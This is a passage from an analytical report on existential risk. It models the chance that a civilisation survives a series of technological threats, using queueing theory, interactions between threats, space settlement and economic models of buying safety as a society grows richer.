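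Muñoz Morán leaves the yearly risks in this example as symbols. Another example in the report uses 0.2229 percent a year for a dangerous century, or a one in five chance of extinction over the century, and 0.01 percent a year afterwards. With those values, a civilisation has a 64 percent chance of surviving the two filters but only a 35 percent chance of surviving the 10,600 low-risk years, so its chance of reaching the end is 22 percent. The low-risk years reduce its chance of survival more than the filters do because they last more than fifty times as long.

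The risk of human extinction from natural disasters alone is much less than 0.01 percent a year. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) calculate an upper limit of one in 870,000 a year from how long humans have already survived. The genus *Homo* is about 2 million years old, and a constant rate of one in 870,000 a year would have given it only a one-in-ten chance of lasting that long. Applying the same one-in-ten standard to the 200,000-year record of our own species gives a limit of one in 87,000. Their most cautious limit is one in 14,000, because any higher rate would have left *Homo sapiens* less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving 200,000 years.

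Only survivors can make this calculation, which might bias it. If a species needs a very long time to develop science, every species that looks back will find a long record of survival, even where extinction is common. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of how long scientific observers take to appear. If a single chance event produces them, correcting for the bias changes the limits by less than a factor of two, because a species that developed science despite a high extinction rate would probably have done so early and would see only a short record of survival. The bias becomes severe if observers always take a fixed time of nearly 200,000 years to appear. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider that implausible, since chance plays some part in almost all biological and cultural change.

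A background risk from natural disasters of one in 870,000 a year adds about 0.0002 to the cumulative risk from the ten threats if the series lasts 200 years, and 0.001 if it lasts 920. The chance of survival stays at 67 percent either way, with a difference of about 0.06 percentage points. Even at one in 14,000 a year, it would be 66 percent for the shorter series and 63 percent for the longer one. At one in 870,000, natural disasters would add as much cumulative risk as the ten threats only if the series took about 348,000 years, with nearly 39,000 years between threats. Using one in 870,000 for the low-risk periods in Muñoz Morán's example would raise the chance of reaching the end from 22 percent to 63 percent.

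The limit applies only to dangers that earlier humans also faced, so it does not settle mixed cases, such as a natural disease spread worldwide by air travel. It is also the wrong figure for Sotos's endpoint, because a disaster could end technical civilisation and leave many people alive. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, cites an estimate that eruptions as large as the Toba supervolcano's 74,000 years ago happen once every 60,000 to 6 million years. It adds that volcanologists doubt whether a single eruption could cause human extinction. If one would still end technical civilisation, the risk from eruptions alone could be as high as one in 60,000 a year, more than ten times the limit for extinction from all natural causes. Over 920 years that comes to about 1.5 percent, which is still small compared with the risk from the ten threats.

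### When the intervals change the threats

In the calculations so far, a safe interval has no effect on how dangerous the next threat is or how long it takes to counter. In practice, people may use the interval to prepare for the next threat, or they may let their defences decay. The table applies some invented effects of this kind to the series with 80-year intervals, again without background risk.

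| Effect | Cumulative risk | Chance of surviving all ten threats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 67% |
| Preparation cuts every window after the first from 20 years to 10 | 0.22 | 80% |
| Loss of expertise lengthens every window after the first to 30 years | 0.58 | 56% |
| Each defence leaves 1 percent of its threat's hazard in place | 0.49 | 61% |
| A collapse after the fifth threat means facing the first five again | 0.60 | 55% |

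Preparation has to work against a threat that nobody has seen yet. A stockpile of vaccine against the last pathogen may be useless against the next one, whereas the ability to design and manufacture new vaccines quickly would shorten many later windows of exposure. Responding to one emergency can build that ability for another. In *The Precipice revisited*, a lecture on how the main existential risks had changed, Ord (2024) observes that Covid-19 exposed weaknesses in global institutions and preparedness but also spurred innovation in vaccines. Economic growth during an interval may also help. An economy that grows by 2 percent a year is almost five times larger after 80 years, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that a richer society is willing to give up more consumption for safety.

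People can also use the time between threats to reduce background risk. In NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test, a spacecraft struck an asteroid and showed that an impact could deflect one. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), a study of how civilisations collapse and recover, lists such programmes, pandemic preparedness and the reduction of nuclear risk among the investments that can lower the yearly hazard.

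Safe intervals can lower a civilisation's chance of survival if dangerous skills spread during them. Suppose the first of the ten threats has a hazard of 0.2 percent a year, and each later threat's hazard is higher by a compounded 0.1 percent for every calendar year before it appears, because more people could use it. The chance of surviving all ten is then about 65 percent without intervals and 52 percent with them. This growth is far slower than the rates considered earlier for E, but it more than doubles the hazard over nine centuries.

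Old threats can also return, because a defence rarely removes the knowledge of how to carry out the attack. A chart in the 2021 paper by Sotos shows nuclear weapons and engineered plagues persisting from the time they first appear. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice*, a critical examination of the time of perils hypothesis, points out that existential risks must be solved and then kept solved indefinitely. Muñoz Morán uses the term "persistence" for how long a protective measure works. A law might last five years before a new government repeals it, while a space-based asteroid shield might last thousands of years.

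The fourth row of the table shows the effect of slightly leaky defences. If each defence lets through 1 percent of the original hazard, the chance of surviving the 920 years is 61 percent, compared with 66 percent when the same ten threats follow without a break. The intervals lower the chance of survival because they give the remaining hazard from each countered threat more time to cause a catastrophe. Intervals are therefore only approximately safe, and they become less safe as countered threats accumulate.

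Expertise can disappear without anyone deciding to abandon it. In an interval of 80 years, almost everyone who had helped to counter the last threat would die. Preparations can falter much sooner, as they did in 2025, when budget cuts disrupted the 100 Days Mission only five years after the Covid-19 pandemic began. In *Fermi and Lotka*, a philosophical paper on why advanced species may be rare, Peacock (2018) sees no reason to expect existential threats at regular intervals. A benign period of perhaps 10,000 years might therefore lull a species into a false sense of security. Peacock counts the resulting lack of foresight among the most significant risks that a species creates for itself.

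The greatest loss of knowledge would come from a collapse that people survived. If the survivors rebuilt, they would have to pass through the same threats again, even though the time without technology and its dangers might look like a safe interval. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower at first, but humanity would then largely have to relive the past century's nuclear standoffs and biotechnological hazards, and with enough repetitions a catastrophe would presumably be inevitable. In the last row of the table, repeating five threats once lowers the chance of survival from 67 to 55 percent. This applies when the endpoint is existential catastrophe, since Sotos's wider definition would count the collapse itself as the end.

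A successful defence can create the next threat. Peacock uses the writer Ronald Wright's idea of a "progress trap", in which an innovation overcomes one challenge to survival but its side effects become another. His example is humanity's dependence on fossil fuels. The interval between two such threats depends on how the civilisation countered the first, and a defence that works quickly but has dangerous side effects may leave no safe interval.

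## Threats that overlap, and limits on defensive capacity

A civilisation may have no safe interval simply because the next threat appears before anyone has countered the last, as nuclear weapons did during the CFC window. If threats appear at unpredictable times, chance affects how many are open at once and how long each exposed period (an unbroken stretch of exposure) lasts.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, deals with problems of this kind. In a typical queue, customers arrive at random and each occupies a server for a while. Here the customers are threats and the servers are teams working on defences. An exposed period corresponds to a "busy period" in queueing theory, which lasts as long as at least one customer is present.

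Nobody appears to have applied these queues to existential threats before this report, and the numbers in its worked cases are invented. Neither *Universal Doomsday* nor Sotos models threats that arrive at random and compete for defenders. The nearest precedents come from computer security. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), for example, treats a system's unrepaired flaws as customers in a queue.

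### When every threat has its own defenders

Suppose that threats appear at an average rate of λ per year, and that the chance of a new one is the same every year, whatever has happened recently. If λ is 1/50, a threat appears every 50 years on average, but two may come in the same decade, and about one century in seven has none. The time a threat stays open can vary, but averages α years. Suppose also that there are always enough people to start work on a defence as soon as a threat appears.

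This is the M/G/∞ queue. M stands for "memoryless" arrivals, G for a "general" distribution of service times, which means that any distribution will do, and ∞ for an unlimited number of servers. The load, ρ, is the arrival rate multiplied by the average time needed to counter a threat:

$$\rho = \lambda\alpha.$$

The load is also the average number of threats open at once. To see why, let $G(s)$ be the probability that a window lasts no longer than $s$ years. A threat that appeared $s$ years ago is still open with probability $1-G(s)$, so the expected number now open is

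$$\lambda\int_0^\infty \left[1-G(s)\right]ds = \lambda\alpha = \rho,$$

because the integral equals the average length of a window. Since threats arrive and close independently of one another, the number open follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent random events. With an average of ρ, the probability that the count is zero is $e^{-\rho}$. In the long run, this is the share of time that is safe.

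A safe interval ends when the next threat appears. Because arrivals have no memory, the average wait for the next one is 1/λ years from the start of the interval, as it is from any other moment. Safe intervals and exposed periods alternate, so the safe share is the mean safe interval divided by the mean length of one interval and one exposed period together. If $B$ is the mean exposed period, then

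$$e^{-\rho} = \frac{1/\lambda}{1/\lambda + B}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad B = \frac{e^{\rho}-1}{\lambda}.$$

Ferreira (2025) gives the same result in *M|D|∞ Queue Busy Period and Busy Cycle Distributions Computational Calculus*. He notes that the mean busy period depends on the average service time but not on how service times vary around it. The table applies the formulas to windows that average 30 years.

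| One threat every | Load (ρ) | Share of time that is safe | Mean safe interval | Mean exposed period | Threats per exposed period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 0.6 | 55% | 50 years | 41 years | 1.8 |
| 10 years | 3 | 5% | 10 years | 191 years | 20 |
| 5 years | 6 | 0.25% | 5 years | about 2,000 years | 403 |

Threats arrive ten times as often in the last row as in the first, but the mean exposed period is almost fifty times as long. The reason is easiest to see if every window lasts exactly 30 years, so that an exposed period continues until 30 years pass without a new threat. When a threat appears every 50 years on average, more than half of all threats are followed by a gap that long. The share falls to one in 20 when threats appear every 10 years on average, and to one in 403 when they appear every 5 years. Because the chance of a long enough gap falls exponentially as the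 arrival rate rises, this last doubling of the rate squares the average number of threats in an exposed period, from 20 to 403.

Slower defences have a similar effect. With one threat every 10 years, lengthening the average window from 30 years to 36 raises the load from 3 to 3.6 and the mean exposed period from 191 years to 356.

Individual exposed periods vary widely around these means. Ferreira computed their distribution for a load of 3 with windows of fixed length. If his unit of time is ten years, this is the case with one threat every 10 years. About 5 percent of exposed periods then last exactly 30 years, because no second threat arrives in time to prolong them. Just over half end within 150 years, but about one in a hundred lasts longer than 800. A randomly chosen exposed year is more likely to fall in one of the long periods, because they contain more years. The period containing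 such a year lasts about 340 years on average, compared with 191 across all exposed periods.

Exposed periods become even less predictable if windows vary in length. *In the Search for the Infinite Servers Queue with Poisson Arrivals* (2021) compares three distributions of service times (here, window lengths) with the same average. When its results are scaled to an average window of 30 years and one threat every 60 years, the mean exposed period is 39 years for all three. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 16 years if every window has the same length and 79 for the third distribution. It is 43 years if window lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which many are short and a few are very long.

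*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* finds that software repair times are heavy-tailed, meaning that a small share of flaws stay open far longer than average. The number of open flaws therefore depends on what happened long ago, even though new flaws arrive independently of earlier ones. If existential threats behaved the same way, a century with many new threats could leave a civilisation with an unusually large number still open centuries later.

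The formulas also hold only if the average window is finite. If one threat in 20 is never countered, the average is infinite, however quickly people counter the rest. With a new threat every 10 years, a permanent one would appear about every 200 years, and no interval after the first would be safe.

### Why exposed time understates the danger

A year with six open threats counts as one year of exposed time, the same as a year with one. *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (2011) counts this way in studying how attackers could find flaws in Firefox by reading its developers' repairs before users received them. An attacker who finds a flaw before the next update has a window of vulnerability that lasts until that update. Knowing a second flaw during those days does not lengthen the window, because the attacker already has a way in.

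Treating a year with several open threats the same as a year with one is reasonable for an attacker who will certainly use any flaw available, but wrong for threats that each have a small, separate chance of causing a catastrophe, because their hazards add. If each open threat carries a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the long-run average hazard is 0.1 percent times ρ, the average number of open threats. The next table compares this with applying 0.1 percent to each exposed year, however many threats are open.

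| One threat every | Average number open in an exposed year | Yearly hazard, each exposed year counted once | Yearly hazard, hazards added | Risk per century, counted once | Risk per century, hazards added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 1.3 | 0.045% | 0.06% | 4% | 6% |
| 10 years | 3.2 | 0.095% | 0.3% | 9% | 26% |
| 5 years | 6.0 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 9% | 45% |

Going from one threat every 10 years to one every 5 doubles the hazard but barely changes the share of time exposed, which was already 95 percent. Once a civilisation is exposed nearly all the time, that share is no longer a useful guide to risk. The mean exposed period of 2,000 years is also calculated as if nothing ended the civilisation first. At a hazard of 0.6 percent a year, half of all civilisations would be gone within about 120 years, and almost none would survive for 2,000.

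Adding the risks of each technology overstates the total if the same people control several of them, since someone who can already end civilisation may be no more likely to act after learning a second method. Sotos notes in a footnote that an exact treatment would need extra terms for such cases, and suggests modelling each technology separately and using the most pessimistic result. For three open threats at 0.1 percent a year each, this method would give a total of 0.1 percent a year instead of 0.3. His shortcut suits deliberate attacks by a fixed group better than accidents, since a laboratory that works with three dangerous methods can have an accident with any of them.

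Even when hazards add fully, each additional threat shortens the expected survival time by less than the one before. At 0.1 percent a year per threat, a second permanently open threat cuts mean survival from 1,000 years to 500, while a seventh cuts it from 167 to 143. Sotos (2021) applies the same arithmetic to actors, and argues that a superintelligent machine would add little risk to a world where many people could already end civilisation. But this assumes that the machine is about as dangerous as each existing actor. A machine that was a thousand times as likely to act, or that could defeat defences that stop everyone else, could add more risk than all the other actors combined.

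### When defenders can counter only one threat at a time

An unlimited supply of defenders is the most favourable assumption. At the other extreme, a single team counters threats one at a time, and any new threat has to wait until the team is free. This is the M/G/1 queue, where the 1 stands for one server. The window now includes the wait before work begins as well as the work itself, which takes an average time α.

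While the team counters the threat that starts an exposed period, an average of $\lambda\alpha=\rho$ new threats appear. Each of those takes α years to counter, during which ρ more appear on average, and so on. The mean exposed period is therefore

$$\alpha\left(1+\rho+\rho^2+\rho^3+\cdots\right)=\frac{\alpha}{1-\rho},$$

provided ρ is less than 1. With one threat every 50 years and 30 years of work on each, it is 30/0.4, or 75 years, compared with 41 when every threat had its own defenders. The share of safe time falls from 55 percent to 40 percent.

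Each threat also stays open longer. If every defence takes exactly 30 years, threats wait an average of 22.5 years before work starts, so the average window is 52.5 years. If the times vary exponentially around the same average, the window averages 75 years, because one slow defence delays every threat queued behind it. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) uses this exponential version to model software repair. If each open threat carries a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the average total hazard would be 0.06 percent a year with unlimited defenders, about 0.105 percent with one team and fixed times, and 0.15 percent with one team and exponential times. More predictable defence times would therefore reduce risk even if the average stayed at 30 years.

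*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* also includes the time before anyone discovers a flaw, when it is present but not yet in the queue. For existential threats, this hidden period adds to exposure without taking up the team's time. If each threat went unnoticed for 20 years, the average window would grow from 75 to 95 years and the average hazard would rise to 0.19 percent.

As the load approaches 1, small increases greatly lengthen the mean exposed period. With 30 years of work per threat, the mean is 300 years if a threat appears about every 33 years, and 3,000 years if one appears about every 30.3 years. At a load of exactly 1, the mean is infinite. Above 1, the team may still clear its first few threats by luck, but eventually the backlog starts to grow and never clears. At a load of 3, if every threat takes the same time to counter, an exposed period has about a 6 percent chance of ever ending.

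A load of 3 means one threat every 10 years. About ten threats appear in a century and the team counters about three, so the number of open threats grows by nearly seven, and the hazard grows with it. If there are no threats at the start and each open threat adds 0.1 percent a year to the hazard, the chance of survival falls to one half in roughly 140 years. It would take about 250 years if defenders could work on every threat at once.

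More teams would help only if they add capacity. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (2026) models an organisation whose fixed total repair capacity is shared equally among its servers. Dividing one team into three in this way would leave each new team needing 90 years per threat, and the backlog would start to grow without limit at the same arrival rate as before. Three full teams that each need 30 years per threat would triple that rate. To keep up with one threat every 10 years, a civilisation needs at least four such teams, because three would have no spare capacity. For one threat every 5 years, it needs at least seven.

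A real civilisation falls somewhere between the two models. Vaccine designers and arms-control negotiators can work at the same time, and neither group could do much of the other's job. Defences against two new pathogens, however, might need the same laboratories, trial sites and factories. Even defences with nothing technical in common can compete for public money and governments' attention. The relevant capacity is that of the scarcest stage the defences share.

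*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models organisations in which AI speeds up the discovery of software flaws while repair capacity remains finite. The backlog stays stable only if flaws are found more slowly, on average, than the organisation can deal with them. Testing, the risk that a repair breaks something else, and dependence on outside suppliers all limit how fast it can work. The gap between findings and fixes in Project Glasswing looks like such a backlog, though the programme is too recent to show whether the gap will keep growing. A longer list of known flaws need not mean more danger, since the flaws existed before they were found, but the danger does increase if attackers use the same tools to find flaws that defenders have not yet had time to repair.

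With limited capacity, defenders also have to choose which threat to counter first. The order can change the risk considerably, even though a single team takes the same time to clear its backlog either way. Suppose two open threats each take 30 years to counter, one with a hazard of 0.5 percent a year and the other 0.1 percent. Countering the more dangerous one first gives an 81 percent chance of surviving until both are closed, while the opposite order gives 72 percent. If the times differ as well, the team should start with the threat whose removal reduces the hazard most per year of work, so a moderate danger with a quick remedy can come before a greater one that would take a century.

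### Threats that depend on one another

In both queues, threats appear independently and their windows close one by one, but a single defence may close several windows. Suppose that, in addition to the usual separate defences, a broad one arrives at random, once every 50 years on average, and closes every open window but gives no protection against later threats. With unlimited defenders, 30-year windows and one threat every 10 years, the share of safe time rises from 5 percent to 19 percent, and the mean exposed period falls from 191 years to 43. The average number of open threats falls much less, from 3 to about 2.3, and so does the hazard. Broad defences shorten exposed periods, but most of the risk remains unless they arrive more often or also protect against later threats.

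Some broad measures lower the hazard without ending exposure to any particular threat. *An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes*, a forum post on how civilisations collapse and recover, includes a stage at which humanity has at least two self-sustaining settlements, which could be on other planets, in a hollowed-out asteroid or in a very well-maintained bunker system. Each has to be isolated enough to escape at least one kind of catastrophe that would strike the others, and the post assumes that the risk to humanity as a whole may fall as settlements multiply. The people in any one settlement would be no safer from a pathogen released there. A danger that could reach every settlement would also remain, so the benefit depends on which threats have yet to be countered.

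A single breakthrough can open several windows at once. For example, a cheap method of building viruses might make many different attacks possible. Suppose that threats arrive in groups of three every 30 years on average, instead of singly every 10. The load is still 3, but with unlimited defenders and fixed 30-year windows, safe time rises from 5 percent to 37 percent and the mean exposed period falls from 191 years to about 52. The average hazard over all years is unchanged, but it is concentrated in fewer years, so an exposed year has nearly five open threats on average instead of about three.

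Groups of threats are harder to handle when one team has to counter everything. If three threats arrive together every 150 years on average, and each takes 30 years of work, the load is 0.6, the same as for one threat every 50 years. The civilisation is still safe 40 percent of the time, but the mean exposed period triples from 75 years to 225. Even if the team is free when the group arrives, the last of the three threats waits 60 years before anyone starts work on it.

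Threats can also make one another worse. A pandemic might weaken governments and raise tension between nuclear powers, making the combined risk greater than the sum of the two separate risks. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a review of ways to estimate existential risk, notes that extinction risk tends to emerge from interactions between complex social, environmental and economic systems, and that these interactions are hard to model.

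A simple assumption shows how much they could matter. Let every pair of open threats add a further hazard of 0.05 percent a year, half of what one threat carries alone. In the model with unlimited defenders, the average number of pairs is ρ²/2, so the average hazard, in percent per year, becomes

$$0.1\rho + 0.05\times\frac{\rho^2}{2}.$$

Pairs raise the hazard from 0.06 to 0.069 percent a year at a load of 0.6, from 0.3 to 0.525 percent at a load of 3, and from 0.6 to 1.5 percent at a load of 6. Grouping now raises the average hazard too, because more threats are open together when they arrive in threes. At a load of 3, this raises the hazard from 0.525 to 0.675 percent. The figure of 0.05 percent is arbitrary, but any extra hazard from pairs grows with the square of the load, so estimates made by studying each threat alone will be least accurate when many are open.

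One threat can also slow the defence against another, as an epidemic might if it closed the laboratories working on a different pathogen. With a single team and one new threat every 50 years, raising the average work per threat from 30 years to 40 would lengthen the mean exposed period from 75 years to 200. If the work also took longer whenever more threats were open, a team that kept up in quiet times could find threats arriving faster than it could counter them during a crisis. The backlog might then keep growing after the event that started it had ended.

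## Whether the series of threats ends

The queueing models in the last section assume that new threats keep arriving forever. A civilisation may have long safe intervals between threats, but if each one carries the same chance of catastrophe, one will eventually cause it. The civilisation can survive indefinitely only if the threats stop or become less dangerous fast enough.

### When cumulative risk stays finite

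Let $q_i$ be the probability that threat $i$ destroys a civilisation that has survived all the earlier ones. The chance of surviving the whole series is

$$S_\infty = \prod_i (1-q_i).$$

As with a step risk, each threat adds $-\ln(1-q_i)$ to cumulative risk, or about $q_i$ when $q_i$ is small. Provided no single threat is certain to be fatal, the civilisation has some chance of surviving the whole series if and only if the sum of the $q_i$ is finite. The table compares three series that all begin with a 5 percent threat, and a fourth in which the danger falls more slowly.

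| Series | Chance of surviving 10 threats | 100 threats | The whole series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten threats at 5% each | 60% | – | 60% |
| Endless threats at 5% each | 60% | 0.6% | 0 |
| Endless threats, starting at 5% and halving each time | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Endless threats at 5%, 2.5%, 1.67%, 1.25% and so on (5% divided by the threat's number) | 86% | 77% | 0 |

An endless series of threats can be safer than a short one. When the danger halves each time, the probabilities of catastrophe add up to only 10 percent, and nearly all of that comes from the first few threats. In the fourth series the danger also falls towards zero, but the total still grows without limit, so catastrophe is eventually certain. Even then, the chance of survival drops to one half only after about 560,000 threats, or 28 million years at one threat every 50 years.

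Even after the series of threats ends, a civilisation remains at risk if its defences don't remove each hazard completely. In the earlier example of ten threats, a defence that leaves 1 percent of the original hazard in place leaves a risk of 0.002 percent a year. Ten such defences leave a permanent risk of 0.02 percent a year, which gives the civilisation an even chance of ending within about 3,500 years of countering its last threat.

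### Running out of dangerous technologies

The series of threats may end because there may be only so many dangerous things to invent. Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* recounts that a white ball is a technology that greatly increases human welfare, and a black ball is one that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If the urn holds a finite number of balls, the drawing must stop. Bostrom calls roughly that condition technological maturity, in which a civilisation has acquired nearly all physically possible capabilities.

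If the number of threats is finite, a civilisation has some chance of surviving them all, but perhaps a very small one. The chance depends on how many threats remain, which nobody knows. If each has a 5 percent chance of destroying the civilisation, its chance of survival is 36 percent with 20 threats remaining and 0.6 percent with 100.

Even at maturity, when new threats stop arriving, the windows already open stay open, and any hazard left at that point becomes permanent. In the basic model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, every level of technology carries some hazard, so a civilisation that stays at one level forever cannot survive. The argument from a finite urn therefore also needs defences to become complete, or at least to keep improving after invention ends.

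The threats could also end because people choose to stop developing new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe a "Russian roulette" model by the economist Charles Jones, in which each advance carries a risk of catastrophe. If extra consumption loses its value quickly enough, a planner in this model develops technology up to a certain level and then stops. Sotos agrees that a civilisation can give up any technology, but he thinks biotechnology would be unusually hard to give up, because any species that wants to survive will want to cure its genetic diseases, and knowing how to cure them means knowing how to cause them.

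Whether a technology is a black ball depends partly on the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom hypothesises that some technology will probably devastate civilisation unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from acting, the world has no effective way to enforce global agreements, and people's motives vary so widely that somebody will want to cause destruction. Better policing and global governance could make some black balls survivable. According to FBK Magazine, published by an Italian research foundation, Bostrom does not endorse such measures outright, because they could create an Orwellian regime. Sotos leaves open whether anything short of pervasive and perfect surveillance could bring P to zero. Lasting survival requires the hazard to keep falling, though it need not be zero at any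 particular date.

### Defences against whole classes of threat

General defences, such as filtering the air in buildings, can weaken threats that nobody has invented yet. With such defences, the danger could keep falling from one threat to the next, though it need not halve each time. If the first threat carries a 5 percent risk and each defence cuts the danger of every later threat by a tenth, the chance of surviving the endless series is about 60 percent, the same as for ten threats that each carry the full 5 percent risk.

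Sotos doubts that defences can be general enough, because there are far more possible attacks than defences anyone could tailor to them. Influenza A has a genome of about 14,000 nucleotides, the chemical letters of its genetic code. Changing two of them gives about 880 million variants, and changing three gives about 12 trillion. Only a small fraction of these would behave differently or escape existing immunity, but the number of candidates grows very quickly with each further change. Sotos also reports that Cooper invokes a computer science theorem that no program can stop every possible piece of invasive, self-replicating software. He is not sure that the theorem strictly applies to biology.

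These arguments are strongest against defences that must recognise the attacker. An air filter removes particles of a given size whatever their genetic sequence, so it would work the same way against all 12 trillion variants. However, filters don't protect people from diseases they catch through food, water or touch.

Two of Sotos's other objections also apply to general defences. The first is that an attack might exploit something organisms cannot live without. For example, every known form of life adjusts the activity of its genes to its surroundings, and if the only defence against an attack were to remove that ability, nobody could use it. The second is that attackers could target the people or machines that decide when to activate a defence, so a civilisation might fail to switch on a working defence in time.

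Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes on existential risk, is more optimistic. In a 2022 comment quoted in the EA Forum's entry on the time of perils, he expects the risk to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, and he lists seven developments that would bring this about. Wealth and technology would protect people from natural disasters, and cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation would protect them from biological threats. Neutral countries could withstand a nuclear winter, the global cooling that might follow a nuclear war, and local production would let disrupted supply chains regrow. Settlements in space would survive a disaster on Earth. AI systems aligned with human aims would block those that are not. Advanced technology would make policies stable, for example through AI police systems that enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

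Shulman gives each development a line or two and doesn't estimate how likely it is. Protection against natural disasters would remove only background risk, which is already tiny, and most of the other developments concern dangers already known. Stable policy matters most for an endless series because it might also cover later inventions. Shulman expects the world to settle into some stable situation eventually, "bouncing around until it does".

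This amounts to a race between safety and catastrophe. If a civilisation faces a hazard of $h$ per year and has a chance $s$ per year of entering a permanently safe state, it reaches safety with probability

$$\frac{s}{s+h}.$$

If the hazard is 0.1 percent a year and the yearly chance of reaching permanent safety is 0.5 percent, a civilisation has an 83 percent probability of reaching safety before a catastrophe. This result depends heavily on the safety being permanent. If a policy lasts 10,000 years and then fails, the civilisation is exposed to the hazard again until it next reaches safety.

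### Settling other planets

A civilisation on several planets might survive indefinitely even if the hazard on each planet never fell. Sotos recommends treating each settled planet as a separate civilisation with its own E and P. Suppose each settlement has a 0.1 percent chance per year of being destroyed and founds another about once every 500 years. Every settlement will eventually fail, but on average new ones appear twice as fast as old ones disappear. The chance of eventually losing all of them is then one in two if the civilisation starts with one settlement, and one in eight if it starts with three.

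The calculation assumes that the settlements fail independently. If there were also a one in 100,000 chance each year of an event that destroyed all of them together, fewer than half of such civilisations would last 70,000 years, however many planets they had settled.

The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the time of perils hypothesis, makes a similar objection. Settlements would quickly protect humanity from asteroids, but Toby Ord estimates in *The Precipice* that natural risk over the next century is only one in 10,000, out of a total of one in six. Most of the rest comes from technologies such as AI and engineered pathogens. Thorstad thinks a group that could kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen could probably get it to Mars too. He accepts that settlements around other stars might give better protection, but they would come much later.

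Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, replies that with enough settlements only a minority would have to survive. A superintelligent AI might cut its world off from communication, some settlers might give up modern technology, and others might fall back to Neolithic conditions after a disaster. Rendall adds that this does not show people should expand into space, because the attempt could create worse risks. Whether a Neolithic settlement counts as a survivor depends on the endpoint, since it has escaped extinction but has ended as a technical civilisation in Sotos's sense.

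Settlement may also come too late. Sotos expects civilisations to master biotechnology long before they can travel between stars, so they would have to survive their first biological threats on one planet.

### Why a richer society might buy more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the most developed argument that the hazard will fall. They argue that existential risk could follow the same path as pollution in the "environmental Kuznets curve", the hypothesis that pollution rises as a poor country industrialises and falls once its people are rich enough to care more about clean air than about extra goods.

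In their model, $A$ is the most that a society could consume with its current technology, and it grows at a steady rate. The society actually consumes a share $x$ of this and gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for things like pandemic detection or by banning risky methods of production. The hazard is

$$\delta = \bar\delta A^{\alpha}x^{\beta}.$$

Here $\bar\delta$ is a constant, $\alpha$ measures how strongly technology raises the hazard, and $\beta$ measures how strongly restraint lowers it. In the main example, $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 2. If technology doubles while consumption stays the same, $x$ falls by half. The technology multiplies the hazard by 2 and the restraint multiplies it by 1/4, so the hazard halves.

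This works only if $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$. Otherwise even a society that spent all its growth on safety could not lower the hazard, and it would avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall towards zero.

A planner then chooses $x$ at each date. While the society is poor, extra consumption is worth a lot relative to the expected future, so the planner gives up nothing for safety and the hazard rises. As the society grows richer, extra consumption matters less and there is more to lose. Eventually the planner starts to make sacrifices for safety, and the hazard begins to fall.

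Whether it falls fast enough depends on $\gamma$, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as consumption grows. A 1 percent rise in consumption is worth the same to rich and poor if $\gamma$ is 1, and less to the rich if $\gamma$ is above 1. At 1.5, the value Trammell and Aschenbrenner use, each doubling of consumption makes a further 1 percent rise worth about 29 percent less.

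The best policy balances the benefit of consuming 1 percent more against the cost of the extra danger, which is proportional to the hazard multiplied by the value of civilisation's future. When $\gamma$ is above 1, the value of the future approaches a ceiling while the benefit of more consumption keeps shrinking, so the hazard has to shrink too. It eventually falls exponentially, cumulative risk is finite, and civilisation has a chance of lasting. When $\gamma$ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1 divided by time, which is too slow to keep cumulative risk finite, as in the fourth series in the table. When $\gamma$ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level above zero. In this model, lasting survival is therefore possible only if $\gamma$ is greater than 1.

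Many economic estimates of $\gamma$ are above 1, so this condition is plausible. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, the hazard is 0.1 percent a year today, peaks in about 25 years and then declines, and the chance of lasting survival from today is 65 percent. They chose several of the parameters for illustration, so the 65 percent is not a forecast.

The same parameters imply enormous sacrifices. In the long run, the share of its potential consumption that the society actually consumes falls by 1.2 percent a year, so three centuries after the decline begins it is giving up about 97 percent. People would still get richer, because potential consumption grows faster than the share falls. The world currently spends far less than this. Ord estimated that it spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure greatly understates the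 true sacrifice, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and safety measures that people adopt partly for other reasons.

Growth also has to continue for a very long time. With these parameters, the hazard would take more than 1,700 years to fall to the natural limit of one in 870,000 a year, by which time potential consumption would have grown roughly a quadrillionfold. If physical limits stopped growth earlier, the hazard would stop falling too. This argument is therefore hard to reconcile with the hope that technological maturity will end the series, unless the hazard is already negligible by then.

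Thorstad criticised an earlier version by Aschenbrenner in which consumption caused the risk. He argued that people who think existential risk is high mostly fear new technologies, and that cutting consumption would do little about those. In the later model, technology can raise the hazard directly, which answers that objection. The model assumes that $\beta$ exceeds $\alpha$, which means that a rich enough society can always buy more safety. An attack like the one Sotos describes, with no possible defence, could break this assumption unless the society could ban the technology behind it.

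Thorstad also points out that safety is a global public good. A country that pays for it receives only part of the benefit, so it would rather other countries paid. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a planner who avoids this problem, and they cite work by Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that actual policy falls far short of optimal, even by conventional economic standards. A government that reacts late could still follow the same curve at a higher level of risk, but the hazard would keep rising if it never reacted.

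### If danger accelerates

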